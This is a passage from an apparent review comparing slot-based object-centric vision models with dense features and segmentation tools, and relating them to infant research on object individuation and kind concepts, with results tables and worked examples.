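### Cutting objects out of the image

Rubinstein and colleagues tested their proposal with OCCAM (Object-Centric Classification with Applied Masks), a procedure that needs no training of its own. It classifies a photograph in four steps:

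1. A segmentation model divides the image into regions and produces a mask for each.
2. For each mask, OCCAM paints everything outside it gray, crops the picture to the region and enlarges it to the original size.
3. An image network such as CLIP encodes each cut-out separately.
4. OCCAM picks the cut-out most likely to show the main object and classifies that one alone.

If the mask is accurate, the mug's vector can't contain information about the book, because the network never receives the book's pixels. By contrast, Brady and colleagues found that slots can contain information about other objects. But cropping and enlarging remove the object's position and size, which an auditor would have to recover from the mask.

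The table compares three slot models with two segmentation models, High-Quality Entity Segmentation (HQES) and the Segment Anything Model (SAM). FT-DINOSAUR is a version of DINOSAUR that also adapts its image network. The test scenes contain scanned everyday objects on detailed backgrounds, with 3 to 10 objects in MOVi-C and 11 to 23 in MOVi-E.

| Model | MOVi-C, foreground ARI | MOVi-C, mBO | MOVi-E, foreground ARI | MOVi-E, mBO |
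|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotDiffusion | 66.9 | 43.6 | 67.6 | 26.4 |
| DINOSAUR | 67.0 | 34.5 | 71.1 | 24.2 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | 73.3 | 44.2 | 71.1 | 29.9 |
| HQES | 79.3 | 65.4 | 87.2 | 63.8 |
| SAM | 79.7 | 73.5 | 84.7 | 69.7 |

On the crowded scenes, the segmentation models more than double the best slot model's mBO. However, they learned from images with masks (about 151,000 images for HQES and 11 million for SAM), while the slot models had to discover objects without masks. The masks also determined what counts as one thing, which is not always something that moves as a unit.

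Rubinstein and colleagues reply that object-centric learning has no good reason to avoid labels, and that infants also learn from more than still images. They are right about infants, but what infants get is motion and depth, not object outlines. The results therefore support using segmentation models as tools more than they support any claim about how objects can be learned.

Rubinstein and colleagues used images with misleading backgrounds to test whether separating objects is useful. The table gives CLIP's percentage accuracy on four sets of such images. For Waterbirds and UrbanCars, the figure is the accuracy on the group of images where the model did worst.

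| Input to CLIP | Object chosen using the true label? | Waterbirds | ImageNet-9 | ImageNet-D | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | – | 83.6 | 91.9 | 17.6 | 87.2 |
| FT-DINOSAUR cut-out | No | 83.8 | 84.0 | 52.4 | 95.2 |
| HQES cut-out | No | 86.8 | 88.6 | 60.4 | 95.2 |
| FT-DINOSAUR cut-out | Yes | 92.1 | 93.8 | 57.7 | 98.4 |
| HQES cut-out | Yes | 96.0 | 95.2 | 68.0 | 100.0 |

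The best figures, including the 100% on UrbanCars, come from a version that nobody could use in practice because it needs to know the correct answer. It picks the cut-out for which the classifier gives that answer the highest probability. Rubinstein and colleagues include it to measure the quality of the masks separately from the choice of object. The measure is generous, because a single lucky cut-out is enough to make the answer right.

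The usable version picks the cut-out for which the predictions of five CLIP models are most certain on average. Its gains are smaller, and on ImageNet-9 it does worse than CLIP with the whole photograph. Deciding which object matters is therefore still hard after the objects have been separated.

OCCAM also shows how a person might use separated objects to check an explanation. CounterAnimals contains photographs of animals in common settings, such as polar bears on snow, and in unusual ones, such as polar bears on dirt. CLIP is 15.0 percentage points less accurate on the unusual photographs. When Rubinstein and colleagues removed the backgrounds with HQES masks, a gap of 8.5 points remained, so much of the difference probably arises because the animals in the unusual photographs are harder to recognise, not because CLIP relies on backgrounds.

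### Grouping inside pretrained models

Li and colleagues looked for objects in vision models that have no slots. Their probe takes the vectors of two patches, *x* and *y*, and estimates the probability that both patches lie on the same object, a property they call IsSameObject. The best version of the probe computes

IsSameObject(*x*, *y*) = σ(*x*ᵀ*W*₁ᵀ*W*₂*y* + *b*)

Here *W*₁ and *W*₂ are learned matrices that turn each patch vector into a much shorter one, *b* is a constant, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The probe takes the dot product of the two short vectors. *W*₂ is a copy of *W*₁ with the signs of some rows flipped, so the order of the patches makes no difference.

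An invented example shows why the probe has to multiply. Suppose one number in each patch vector is +1 on the mug and −1 on the book. Multiplying the numbers from two patches gives +1 if the patches are on the same object and −1 if they are not. Adding them gives 2 for two mug patches, −2 for two book patches and 0 for a mixed pair, so no single cut-off on the sum separates matching pairs from mixed ones. In the experiments, probes that multiplied did much better than a probe that added, and also did better than probes that first assigned each patch to a class or an object and then compared the assignments.

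Li and colleagues trained the probes on ADE20K, a set of photographs with outlined objects. Most pairs of patches lie on different objects, so a probe that always predicted "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. The table shows the best layer of each of four large Vision Transformers. DINOv2 is a successor to DINO, and MAE stands for masked autoencoder.

| Model | What it learned to do | Accuracy (%) | Points above 72.6% |
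|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Give matching outputs for altered views of an image | 90.2 | 17.6 |
| Supervised model | Predict ImageNet labels | 84.2 | 11.6 |
| CLIP | Match images with captions | 82.9 | 10.3 |
| MAE | Fill in hidden patches | 76.3 | 3.7 |

Because the models have similar architectures, Li and colleagues conclude that grouping comes from the training objective. They suggest that DINOv2's training rewards features that stay constant for an object because altered views of an image usually contain the same objects.

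They also made a picture with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In the early layers of DINOv2, the probe grouped patches with similar surfaces. In the middle layers, it separated the individual cars, including the identical ones. In the later layers, it increasingly grouped all the red cars together. An auditor who looked only at the last layer would therefore see kinds of object rather than the individual objects that the middle layers distinguish.

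The model seems to use this information. Li and colleagues took the part of each patch's vector that the probe reads and shuffled it across patches. When they retrained a segmentation step on the result, the score for outlining individual objects fell from 35.1 to 28.2. Replacing that part with its average over the patch's object instead raised the score to 37.0. But this analysis assumes that the probe cleanly separates grouping from other features, and segmentation was the only later task they tested. They do not claim to have shown that grouping causes better performance.

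### How far the grouping reaches

An object's patches mostly lie near one another, so high accuracy may reveal little about whether a probe can link distant parts. Singal used the same kind of probe to measure how often it links two patches of one object as the distance *d* between them grows. The results fit the curve

*P*(same | *d*) = *a* e^(−*d*/λ) + *c*

The first term shrinks with distance, falling to about 37% of its previous value with each additional λ patches. The constant *c* is the floor at any distance. For DINOv3, the next model in the DINO series, λ was about 5.5 patches and *c* about 0.43 on COCO photographs. The probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest patches to 0.44 for those more than fifteen patches apart. The curve for CLIP was similar, with λ about 7.6 and *c* about 0.42. In MAE, the signal was close to chance.

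The effect of distance explains why the probe does badly on large objects. On ADE20K, it correctly linked 97.5% of same-object pairs on objects of two to four patches, but only 61.6% on objects of 64 patches or more. When Singal compared pairs at the same distance, accuracy was nearly the same for objects of different sizes. The probe would usually link patches of a mug in the corner of a photograph, but it might fail to link patches at opposite edges of a mug that filled the frame. Whether an object was partly covered made no difference once Singal had controlled for size.

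The size of the decline depends on the probe. In DINOv3, the decline from near to far pairs was 0.19 with one type of probe and 0.44 with another. Singal therefore treats only the existence of the decline as a property of the model. Singal also acknowledges that some decline is unsurprising, because neighbouring patches tend to have similar features.

The floor is more informative because nearness can't explain it. It seems to reflect class, which fits the probe's gap of 12 to 13 points for same-class objects. A simple measure of feature similarity showed a gap of only 5 to 6 points. On COCO, the probe's gap reached 27.8 points for objects smaller than 24 patches, so two small mugs on a desk are a difficult case even though each is well within range. The probe also joined parts to wholes, such as a handle to its mug, as readily as it joined two patches of the whole.

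In *Objects as Addresses* (2026), Sabri, Bilodeau and colleagues found a clearer signal in the attention heads of the same kind of network. Attention heads control which other patches each patch takes information from. The test uses only objects of the same category, with equal numbers of same-object and different-object patch pairs at every distance and direction. They report the chance that a random same-object pair scores higher than a random different-object pair, so 0.5 means guessing. Before they balanced the distances, nearness alone scored 0.79.

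In the balanced test, similarity between ordinary patch vectors scored 0.55 to 0.63 across eight models, while the best measure taken from attention heads scored 0.62 to 0.81. Patches of one object tend to take information from the same region of the image, even when they look different. In photographs of several people, the average position of that region scored 0.935 at predicting whether two different body parts belonged to the same person, compared with 0.651 for patch vectors.

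Sabri and colleagues then took a single head in DINOv2 and grouped patches by the part of its computation that helps select this region. On 1,587 COCO scenes with repeated objects, this gave a foreground ARI of 0.615, compared with 0.289 for DINOv2's final features and 0.356 for the slot model SPOT. Background patches stayed fragmented, so the method doesn't yield complete masks. But the result shows a network can distinguish two people in one part of its computation and merge them in another.

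They also tried to redirect the same head. When they changed the relevant part of the computation for a patch on person A, the patch took its information from person B, but later heads that distinguish individuals still favoured person A. An auditor who made this edit would change one step of the computation without changing which person the patch belonged to in the rest of the network.

### Slots against the features they came from

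*Lost in the Slots* reports the most detailed comparison of slots with dense features. Dey and colleagues connected different vision models to pretrained language models and compared their answers to questions about photographs. They first trained a small network to convert visual vectors into a form the language model could use, then trained that network and the language model together on visual instructions. They used the same procedure whether the vectors were patches or slots.

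Their design corrects weaknesses in *Exploring the Effectiveness of Object-Centric Representations in Visual Question Answering* (2024), which found slots competitive with pretrained vision models. The earlier study trained small language models from scratch on the same data sets it used for testing, and the models chose answers from a fixed list.

The table shows results with Phi-4, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters. RefCOCO tests whether the system can locate the thing a phrase describes, and the table gives results for the first of its three parts. POPE tests whether the system can tell if an object is present, GQA has questions about properties and relations, and CV-Bench tests counting and spatial judgement. GLASS is a slot model that uses an image generator.

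| Visual input | RefCOCO | POPE | GQA | CV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, dense features | 46.2 | 80.2 | 54.4 | 58.4 |
| SPOT slots, from DINO | 25.5 | 79.9 | 48.8 | 54.4 |
| DINOv2, dense features | 65.5 | 86.8 | 61.9 | 62.9 |
| DINOSAURv2 slots, from DINOv2 | 31.0 | 81.8 | 53.7 | 57.8 |
| FT-DINOSAUR slots, from DINOv2 | 43.9 | 82.5 | 54.3 | 55.5 |
| GLASS slots, from DINOv2 | 39.3 | 81.6 | 53.4 | 57.3 |

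The gap is largest for pointing. Every slot model built on DINOv2 located things less accurately than dense features from the older DINO. Slot models also did worse at counting, which a list of separate objects ought to make easy. Dense DINOv2 scored 56.1 on the counting questions, and the best slot model scored 46.4. Slots sometimes did better on questions about distance in three dimensions. With the largest language model tested, for example, GLASS scored 65.5 and DINOv2 scored 62.0.

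The slot models in the table supply far fewer vectors, typically seven per image, which might be too few to hold the information needed. Dey and colleagues therefore ran FT-DINOSAUR with 64 and 144 slots. Paired with Vicuna, another language model, it scored 82.3 on POPE with 7 slots, 83.7 with 64 and 83.2 with 144. Dense features scored 86.8.

They next separated the quality of the masks from the quality of the vectors. For each slot's mask *M*ⱼ, they discarded the slot vector and used the plain average of the DINOv2 patch vectors *f*ᵢ inside the mask:

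*z*ⱼ = (1/|*M*ⱼ|) Σᵢ *f*ᵢ, summing over the patches *i* in *M*ⱼ

The table compares the two kinds of vector. MME is a broad test of perception and reasoning. The category column shows how often a simple predictor identified the object's class.

| Masks from | Slots | MME, slot | MME, average | Category, slot (%) | Category, average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOSAURv2 | 7 | 1,510 | 1,537 | 62.8 | 62.8 |
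| FT-DINOSAUR | 7 | 1,436 | 1,614 | 49.1 | 61.2 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | 64 | 1,433 | 1,584 | 66.4 | 74.6 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | 144 | 1,453 | 1,600 | 68.9 | 77.7 |

For FT-DINOSAUR, averaging works much better than the learned slots. Dey and colleagues conclude that the slot-encoding process loses information beyond what is lost by compressing an object into one vector. But the two methods nearly tie for DINOSAURv2, so this conclusion is less general than it sounds. FT-DINOSAUR adapts the image network and gives each slot 256 numbers instead of DINOSAURv2's 768, and either difference could account for much of the loss.

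The averages also show that good masks help. When the vectors were computed in the same way, FT-DINOSAUR's masks led to better answers than DINOSAURv2's on all three question sets, including 58.5 against 56.2 on CV-Bench. An auditor could therefore take regions from a slot model and a vector for each region from the dense features, but the vectors would still be unlabelled.

Dey and colleagues also tested grouping directly. They compared the IsSameObject probe on dense features with a rule that two patches belong together if they fall in the same slot. The table gives percentage accuracy by object size.

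| Method | Large | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on dense features | 71.1 | 79.6 | 79.2 |
| FT-DINOSAUR slots | 75.4 | 76.9 | 69.8 |
| DINOSAUR slots | 68.3 | 76.7 | 74.7 |
| GLASS slots | 69.0 | 67.2 | 62.1 |

The exception for large objects fits Singal's finding that the signal fades with distance, since a slot can join two distant patches without comparing them directly. The comparison also gives the probe an advantage, because it was trained on human outlines and the slots were not.

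Dense features also have failures. When Dey and colleagues blacked out everything in a photograph that a question didn't mention, the vision-language model Qwen-2.5-VL's score on POPE rose from 78.7 to 81.9. The improvement remained when they left the image network unchanged and altered only the background vectors it passed on, which suggests that irrelevant objects had been interfering with the language model's answers. Selecting objects could therefore help even if slots are a poor way to store them.

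### Where slots keep up or do better

Singh and colleagues used a similar method and reached a more favourable conclusion. Their slot models supplied 7 vectors per image, compared with DINOv2's 196. With the language model Qwen2-7B, the slot model DINOSAURv2 scored 82.5 on POPE, close to DINOv2's 83.3, and 56.7 against 58.4 on images with unusual textures and backgrounds. It scored much lower than DINOv2 on general questions about photographs (VQAv2), 66.2 against 74.9.

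Slot models also did worse than DINOv2 on SugarCrepe, where a model must choose between a true caption and a false one, which may have two attributes swapped. The best slot model scored 83.2, while DINOv2 scored 88.1. This counts against the claim that slots solve binding, because representing objects separately should make swapped attributes easy to detect.

Singh and colleagues confirm that mask scores are a poor guide to usefulness. FT-DINOSAUR had much better masks than DINOSAURv2 (36.1 against 28.4 in instance mBO) but answered fewer general questions correctly. Their joint metric gives wrong answers zero and scores right answers by the overlap between the objects relevant to the question and the slots that most influenced the answer.

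The best model answered 71.4% of these questions correctly but scored only 15.9% on the joint metric, which works out to an average overlap of about 22% for its correct answers. Estimates of influence are imprecise, and another way of computing them gave even lower scores. But the result suggests that a correct answer about the mug often depends heavily on slots that don't cover the mug. Readable labels on the slots would then give a misleading explanation of the answer.

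The best evidence for slots comes from tests on new combinations of familiar properties. Montero, Bowers and Malhotra (2024), in *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation*, found that object-centric models can handle such combinations, whereas models designed to separate properties but not objects had mostly failed. Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, tested this in three rendered worlds. In CLEVRTex, for example, where shape, size and material define 192 possible objects, they kept 20% of the objects for testing and trained on 80%, 40% or 20% of the full set, so that each property was familiar but the test combinations were new.

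The table shows the percentage of questions about new combinations in CLEVRTex that were answered correctly. "Small" and "large" refer to the size of the network that answers the questions.

| Visual input | Vectors | Small, 80% | Small, 40% | Small, 20% | Large, 80% | Large, 40% | Large, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 patches | 256 | 69.5 | 58.8 | 50.0 | 85.4 | 70.3 | 55.4 |
| DINOSAURv2 slots | 7 | 76.5 | 71.1 | 55.6 | 82.5 | 73.3 | 55.5 |
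| DINOv2, compressed by an attention layer | 7 | 68.3 | 54.0 | 47.7 | 78.9 | 67.9 | 53.7 |
| DINOv2, k-means centres | 7 | 53.0 | 49.7 | 46.9 | 52.8 | 49.0 | 46.3 |

Slots helped most when the answering network was small. Other ways of reducing an image to seven vectors did worse, so the advantage was not only due to having fewer vectors. In the other two worlds, slots were at most 1.6 points better with the small network and up to 3.5 points worse with the large one. Kapl and colleagues also trained a new slot model on each data set but left DINOv2 unchanged, so the slots could adapt to the scenes.

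As a control, they gave a network the true properties of every object, and it still struggled to reach 80% on new combinations after training on the smallest set. An accurate list of concepts therefore doesn't ensure that the model using it will treat "red" the same way on an unfamiliar object.

Slots also helped a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a cube. In *More Structure, Not More Capacity*, the arm succeeded in 55.0% of attempts with SPOT slots and 32.6% with a single dense vector for the whole scene. A grid of sixteen dense vectors did no better than the single vector.

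These findings are compatible with *Lost in the Slots*. Slots seem to help when the scenes are simple or the system using them is small, because they partly sort the scene into objects in advance. A large language model can do more of that sorting itself and benefits from the detail that slots discard.

### Auditing features that are not a list

More information helps an auditor only if they can find it. The IsSameObject probe scores each pair of patches, giving 19,110 scores for a 14 by 14 grid, but these scores do not determine a set of objects. The probe might link a mug's rim to its handle and its handle to its base, but not its rim to its base. Someone has to choose a cut-off and a rule for such conflicts, and each choice can produce a different list. Dey and colleagues see this flexibility as an advantage, because a high cut-off picks out small things and a low one large things, but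 it also makes the inventory less stable.

Even with a perfect grouping of patches, an auditor would not know what each group contains. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* points out that a model may represent which patches belong together without representing which features belong together. To learn whether the model connects "red" with the mug, an auditor needs another probe, with labelled examples of colours on particular objects.

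A negative result from a probe is also hard to interpret. Li and colleagues found little grouping in MAE's patch vectors, and Singal found almost none. But in the attention heads of an MAE model, Sabri and colleagues found one of the strongest signals of any model they tested, a score of 0.81. An auditor who relied on the patch vectors would have concluded that the model barely distinguishes individual objects.

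Slots and cut-outs at least show an auditor things nobody asked about, such as a slot that covers the tabletop. A probe for mugs and books would not reveal that the model also uses the desk's wood grain, because the auditor would first have to suspect wood grain and then collect labels for it.

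## The view that an object is not yet a concept

If a model grouped the patches of a desk scene perfectly, with or without slots, an auditor would learn that the scene contains three things and where they are, but not that they are a mug, a book and a lamp. In their work on infants, Kaldy and Leslie (2005) call this the difference between individuation, which is detecting a new object and setting up a representation of it, and identification, which is using an object's features to work out which object it is. On the view discussed here, slots and masks achieve individuation at best, and an inventory of concepts needs more.

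Kind concepts affect how many things there are, as well as what they are called. Xu and Carey borrow the example of a junk car in a crusher. The metal follows one continuous path, but adults say that at some point the car stopped existing and a lump of metal took its place. If something on a windowsill is bigger than it was last month, it may be the same plant but can't be the same chair, because the sortals "plant" and "chair" have different rules about what counts as the same thing.

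### What "gavagai" leaves open

In 1960, the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist trying to translate an unknown language without an interpreter. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". The linguist can test this guess by asking "Gavagai?" in front of other things. If the speaker says yes to a brown rabbit and no to a white cat, the word means neither "white" nor "animal".

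Tests of this sort cannot rule out other translations. "Gavagai" might refer to the attached parts of a rabbit, to brief stages in a rabbit's life, or to the single scattered whole that all rabbits make up. Anyone who points to a rabbit also points to all of these. Asking whether this is the same gavagai as before would help only if the linguist had already translated "the same", and the linguist could adjust that translation to fit any of the candidates.

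In practice, linguists choose "rabbit". Quine thought they follow a rule, quoted in *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013), that a short expression probably refers to something lasting and fairly uniform that moves as a whole against its background. This is close to a Spelke object. Quine recommended the rule but insisted that the linguist imposes it on the evidence. If Carey is right that young infants already have the concept of a physical object, speakers of every language probably share the rule. It would then be a good guess about them, but it would not answer Quine's argument, because infants' looking times are also only behaviour.

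The rule excludes rabbit parts, rabbit stages and the scattered whole, but it doesn't distinguish between "rabbit", "animal", "pet" and "white thing", because all of these apply to the same moving whole. An auditor reading the codes of an object-centric model has a similar problem. If a slot covers the whole rabbit, its code H2 probably doesn't mean "ear", but the auditor must look at other objects with that code to find out whether it means "rabbit" or "white". If the model processes single images, the auditor also can't distinguish rabbits from rabbit stages, because the model's task doesn't require matching a rabbit across images.

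### A duck, a ball and one screen

Xu and Carey tested whether infants use kinds to work out how many objects are present. An experimenter hid a toy duck and a ball behind a wide screen. She brought the duck out on one side and put it back, then did the same with the ball on the other side. After several repetitions, she removed the screen to reveal either both toys or only one. Adults infer from the difference between a duck and a ball that there are two toys, so a single toy should surprise them.

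Infants generally prefer looking at two different toys to looking at one. Xu and Carey measured this preference in a baseline group that saw only the final displays. Infants who expect two toys should show a weaker preference than this group, because a single toy would surprise them and they would look at it longer. The table gives average looking times in seconds for groups of 16 infants from two of the five experiments.

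| Age and what the infants saw first | One object | Two objects | Infants who looked longer at two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months, nothing (baseline) | 8.3 | 11.7 | 12 |
| 10 months, different toys one at a time | 7.3 | 10.3 | 15 |
| 10 months, both toys together, then one at a time | 6.7 | 6.8 | 5 |
| 10 months, familiar objects one at a time | 6.9 | 10.7 | 13 |
| 12 months, familiar objects one at a time | 8.7 | 7.7 | 4 |

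Ten-month-olds who had seen the duck and the ball only one at a time behaved like the baseline group. Briefly seeing both toys together was enough to change this, so the preference for two objects was not simply masking what infants expected. The last two rows show results for a ball, a bottle, a cup and a book, which infants knew well from home. Before the test, the 12-month-olds preferred two objects about as strongly as the 10-month-olds did, but during the test most 12-month-olds looked longer at one object.

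The younger infants had noticed that the toys were different but didn't use the difference to count them. In another experiment, infants who saw the same toy come out repeatedly soon looked at it less, while infants who saw two toys in turn did not. Similarly, an auditor who uses a probe to find that a model's vectors distinguish ducks from balls could wrongly conclude that the model treats them as two kinds of thing.

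Xu and Carey suggest that the 10-month-olds did not decide how many objects there were. An adult who sees a leaf on the pavement in the morning and a leaf in the same place in the afternoon might likewise not decide whether there were one or two. They also suggest that much younger infants who distinguish animals from other things may be responding to an animal-like shape, without thinking of each example as "an animal, another animal". A cluster of similar slot vectors could also reflect only a shared appearance.

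Even the older infants' success could be explained by either shape or kind, because a bottle and a ball differ in both. Cacchione, Schaub and Rakoczy (2013) cite evidence that 12-month-olds use a difference in shape between objects of different kinds but ignore a similar difference between two objects of the same kind, such as two cups. This suggests that kind matters, but the objects of different kinds also differed in more ways overall, so the infants may have needed only a larger difference.

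### Do words create the kinds?

Infants begin to understand nouns at about the age when they start to pass this test. Xu and Carey asked parents which of the words "ball", "bottle", "cup" and "book" their infants understood. The thirteen 10-month-olds who knew at most one of the words looked at two objects for about 10 seconds and at one object for about 6. The ten who knew two or three looked at each display for 6 seconds. However, the parents were guessing, and the share who said their 10-month-old understood "ball" was 59% in one experiment and 8% in the other.

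*The Role of Labeling in Acquiring Kind Concepts in Infancy* (Xu, 1998) directly tested the effect of words on 24 nine-month-olds. A voice named each toy as it came out. When infants heard "a ball" and "a duck", they later looked at one object for 8.6 seconds and at two for 7.3. When they heard "a toy" both times, the figures were 5.4 and 7.8. Hearing two different nouns apparently led the infants to expect two objects, but the direct comparison between the conditions did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance.

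Xu (2002), in *The role of language in acquiring object kind concepts in infancy*, suggests that words may act as "essence placeholders". An infant would learn from a new noun that a kind exists before knowing what its members have in common. *Do Early Nouns Refer to Kinds or Distinct Shapes?* supports this idea with evidence that ten-month-olds expected objects to make the same sound if they shared a name and different sounds if they did not.

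Language can't be the only way to acquire such concepts, since *Why Not Just Features?* mentions studies that found similar abilities in other primates. But if words help infants find kinds, a model trained on unlabelled images lacks a source of information that infants have, so its failure to form the kinds that humans use would be less surprising.

### Earlier success in simpler tests

Critics argue that the screen test underestimates infants. Wilcox and Baillargeon (1998), in *Object Individuation in Infancy*, distinguish event mapping from event monitoring. Xu and Carey's test requires mapping, because infants must remember what happened around the screen and compare it with a new scene that has no screen. A monitoring test only requires them to notice whether one continuous event makes sense. Infants successfully used objects' features in a monitoring test at seven and a half months,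 and passed a mapping test at nine and a half months if the event was extremely simple.

The monitoring tests often use a narrow screen. One object goes behind it and a different one comes out the other side. Two objects would both have to be behind the screen for a moment, which is impossible if it is too narrow to hide them both. Wilcox and Baillargeon report in a companion paper that even 4.5-month-old infants interpret such events correctly.

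Wilcox and Schweinle (2002), in *Object individuation and event mapping*, note that Xu and Carey interpret the narrow-screen results differently. One alternative is that a narrow screen makes the two appearances look like a single object on a short path. Infants might then look longer because that object seems to have changed, without inferring that there are two objects.

Despite the disagreement about age, noticing a feature is still different from using it to count objects. Lin and colleagues (2024) describe infants who have learned that a feature such as size matters in a type of event, and who notice when an object's size changes, but who still fail to use size to tell two objects apart. A simple failure to see or attend to the feature can't explain this.

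### Assumptions about new words

Children learning words have to choose between the meanings that Quine listed, and they seem to begin by assuming that a new word names a whole object. Markman and Wachtel (1988) taught three-year-olds a new word while showing them a picture, then asked whether the word meant the whole object or one of its parts. The children chose the part in 20% of trials when the object was unfamiliar, but in 57% when they already had a name for it, presumably because they expected each object to have only one name.

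Children must also decide which other things a word applies to. Two- and three-year-olds tend to group a dog with dog food, but when they hear an unfamiliar name for the dog, they more often group it with another dog. In many studies, children extend names mainly to things of the same shape. Psychologists disagree about whether shape itself guides children or they use it as a clue to what kind of thing an object is.

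These assumptions work for children because the adults who speak to them make the same ones. An auditor who sees ten red mugs assigned the code H2 will probably think of "mug" before "red" or "handle", for the same reasons a child would. The model may not group objects by kind, so the auditor needs to check which codes a red book and a blue mug get before naming H2.

### Which of these is the odd one out?

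Researchers can also compare human and machine categories without asking for names. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees pictures of three objects and picks the one that differs most from the other two. The similarity of a mug and a teapot is the probability that a person shown both picks the third object, averaged over many different third objects.

The choices can reveal the dimensions that people use. A standard method gives each object *i* a list of numbers *x*ᵢ, none of them negative, and predicts the probability that people will leave *i* and *j* together when the third object is *k*:

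*P*(*i*, *j*) = exp(*x*ᵢ · *x*ⱼ) / [exp(*x*ᵢ · *x*ⱼ) + exp(*x*ᵢ · *x*ₖ) + exp(*x*ⱼ · *x*ₖ)]

The lists start out random. Training adjusts them to predict the choices, while a penalty pushes most of the numbers towards zero. Each position in the list then becomes a dimension, which researchers interpret by looking at the objects with the highest values on it.

For example, suppose one dimension is "used for drinks" and the other is "red". A red mug has the values (2, 1), a white teapot (2, 0) and a red book (0, 1). The dot products are 4 for mug and teapot, 1 for mug and book, and 0 for teapot and book. The method predicts that people will pick the book as the odd one out 94% of the time. Someone who cared more about colour might give the mug (1, 2), the teapot (1, 0) and the book (0, 2). The method would then predict that this person picks the teapot 94% of the time.

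In *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) applied this method to people and to VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. The human data were 4.7 million choices about 1,854 objects. For the network, they took the vectors from its second-to-last layer for 24,102 pictures of the same objects. In each set of three pictures, they treated the two whose vectors had the largest dot product as the pair and the third as the odd one out. They repeated this for 20 million sets, then derived 68 dimensions for humans and 70 for the network.

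Two raters judged whether each dimension was mainly visual, such as "round" or "green", mainly semantic, such as "related to food", or a mixture. Semantic dimensions clearly dominated in humans. The network had a larger share of visual and mixed dimensions, as did four other networks. The network's similarities between pictures correlated at 0.55 with those in humans. Correlations between matched dimensions reached 0.80 for the best pairs and declined steadily for the others.

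Most of the network's dimensions still looked readable. The raters found only about 9% of them unclear, compared with 7% of the human dimensions, and newly generated images that strongly activated a dimension usually matched its apparent meaning. Yet the network's dimensions differed substantially from the human ones when the two were compared directly. An auditor could therefore give a dimension a sensible name based on its top examples and still be wrong about how it ranks everything else.

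This result is less informative about models that learn from both text and images, since VGG-16 learned only to classify pictures. Muttenthaler (2025), in *Representational alignment of humans and machines for computer vision*, finds that training data and the training objective affect agreement with humans much more than a model's design or size. VGG-16 also has no slots, but the method needs only one vector per object, so researchers could use it on slots to test whether they group a red mug with teapots or with other red things.

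Muttenthaler also describes ways to make models agree better with human judgements. People organise concepts in a hierarchy, such as mugs and plates under tableware, whereas ordinary training mostly places similar pictures near each other. A simple linear adjustment towards human odd-one-out choices improved large models trained on images and text but not smaller ones. A second method trains a teacher model to imitate human choices and then trains other models to copy its structure. This worked for models of all kinds and made them better with unfamiliar data. The resulting categories are closer to an auditor's, but they come partly from human judgements and still have no names.

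### Tying slots to words

Defenders of slots can reply that a model may find the objects first and learn what they are later, much as infants seem to. Dedhia and Jha (2024), in *Neural Slot Interpreters*, accept that unlabelled slots have no connection to human concepts. They add one by training the slots together with written descriptions of the scenes. Each description lists the objects and their properties, such as category, shape, material and position.

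Earlier methods matched every object in the description to exactly one slot. Neural Slot Interpreters (NSI) lets several descriptions share a slot. It converts slots and object descriptions into vectors of the same length and pairs each description with the slot that gives the largest dot product. If *y*ₖ is the vector for slot *k* and *t*ₙ is the vector for the *n*th object description, the score for a scene and a set of descriptions is

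*S* = Σₙ maxₖ (*y*ₖ · *t*ₙ)

Suppose a photograph has a mug slot and a book slot, and its descriptions are "red mug" and "blue book". If the best dot products are 3 for the mug and 2 for the book, the score is 5. The descriptions of another photograph, "green lamp" and "blue book", might score 1 + 2 = 3. Training raises the score of the correct set relative to the others. People specify which descriptions belong to each photograph, and the model learns to match them to slots.

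The model can do this only if the training scenes vary enough. If the descriptions gave only categories, and mugs and books always appeared together, the model could attach "mug" to the book's slot and "book" to the mug's without lowering its score. This is a version of the gavagai problem that a few scenes with a mug and no book would solve. Dedhia and Jha also report that slots trained with descriptions find objects in photographs better than unsupervised slots do, so the descriptions affect how the model divides the scene as well as what it calls the parts.

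*Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning*, from May 2026, shows more precisely what labels contribute. Like the other model by Tiwari and colleagues, its model divides each slot by property, with one part for whether an object is present. The table shows the model's percentage accuracy on CLEVR for different shares of labelled images.

| Images with labels | Shape | Colour | Size | Material | Object present |
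|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 71.4 | 21.8 | 88.1 | 83.6 | 65.9 |
| 15% | 84.1 | 78.7 | 97.4 | 94.1 | 83.8 |
| 100% | 93.1 | 91.4 | 98.8 | 96.8 | 93.8 |

Guessing among eight colours would be right about 12.5% of the time, so the model had learned little about colour from 1% of the labels. It was also often wrong about whether a slot contained an object, an error that matters even if the inventory doesn't name its entries.

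An experiment with photographs of skin lesions compared two slots, one for the lesion and one for the background, with a single vector for the whole image. With labels for 1% of the images, the diagnosis was correct in 67.7% of cases using the slots and 49.5% using the single vector. With labels for 75%, it was correct in 76.5% using the slots and 90.0% using the single vector. Dividing the image therefore helped only when labels were scarce, at least for images with one object of interest.

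In both systems, people supply the vocabulary and the model learns how to apply it. That may be enough for an auditor who wants to know whether the model can recognise mugs. But a model trained on labelled still images learns which looks go with the word "mug", not the rule for when a mug stops being the same mug, as in the crushed car example. That rule is part of what Xu and Carey mean by a kind concept.

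### Concepts that are not objects

Some concepts, such as substances, have no place in a list of objects, however accurate its labels are. The sand studies suggested that infants don't track a heap as they track an object, but children can still reason about what things are made of. In an experiment in *Ontological Constraints on 2-Year-Olds' Induction of Word Meanings*, children held a heavy object and had to predict which of two others was heavy. They chose the one made of the same material rather than the one of the same kind. A list could record "metal" as a property of a mug, but if the mug were melted down and made into a spoon, its entry would disappear while the metal remained.

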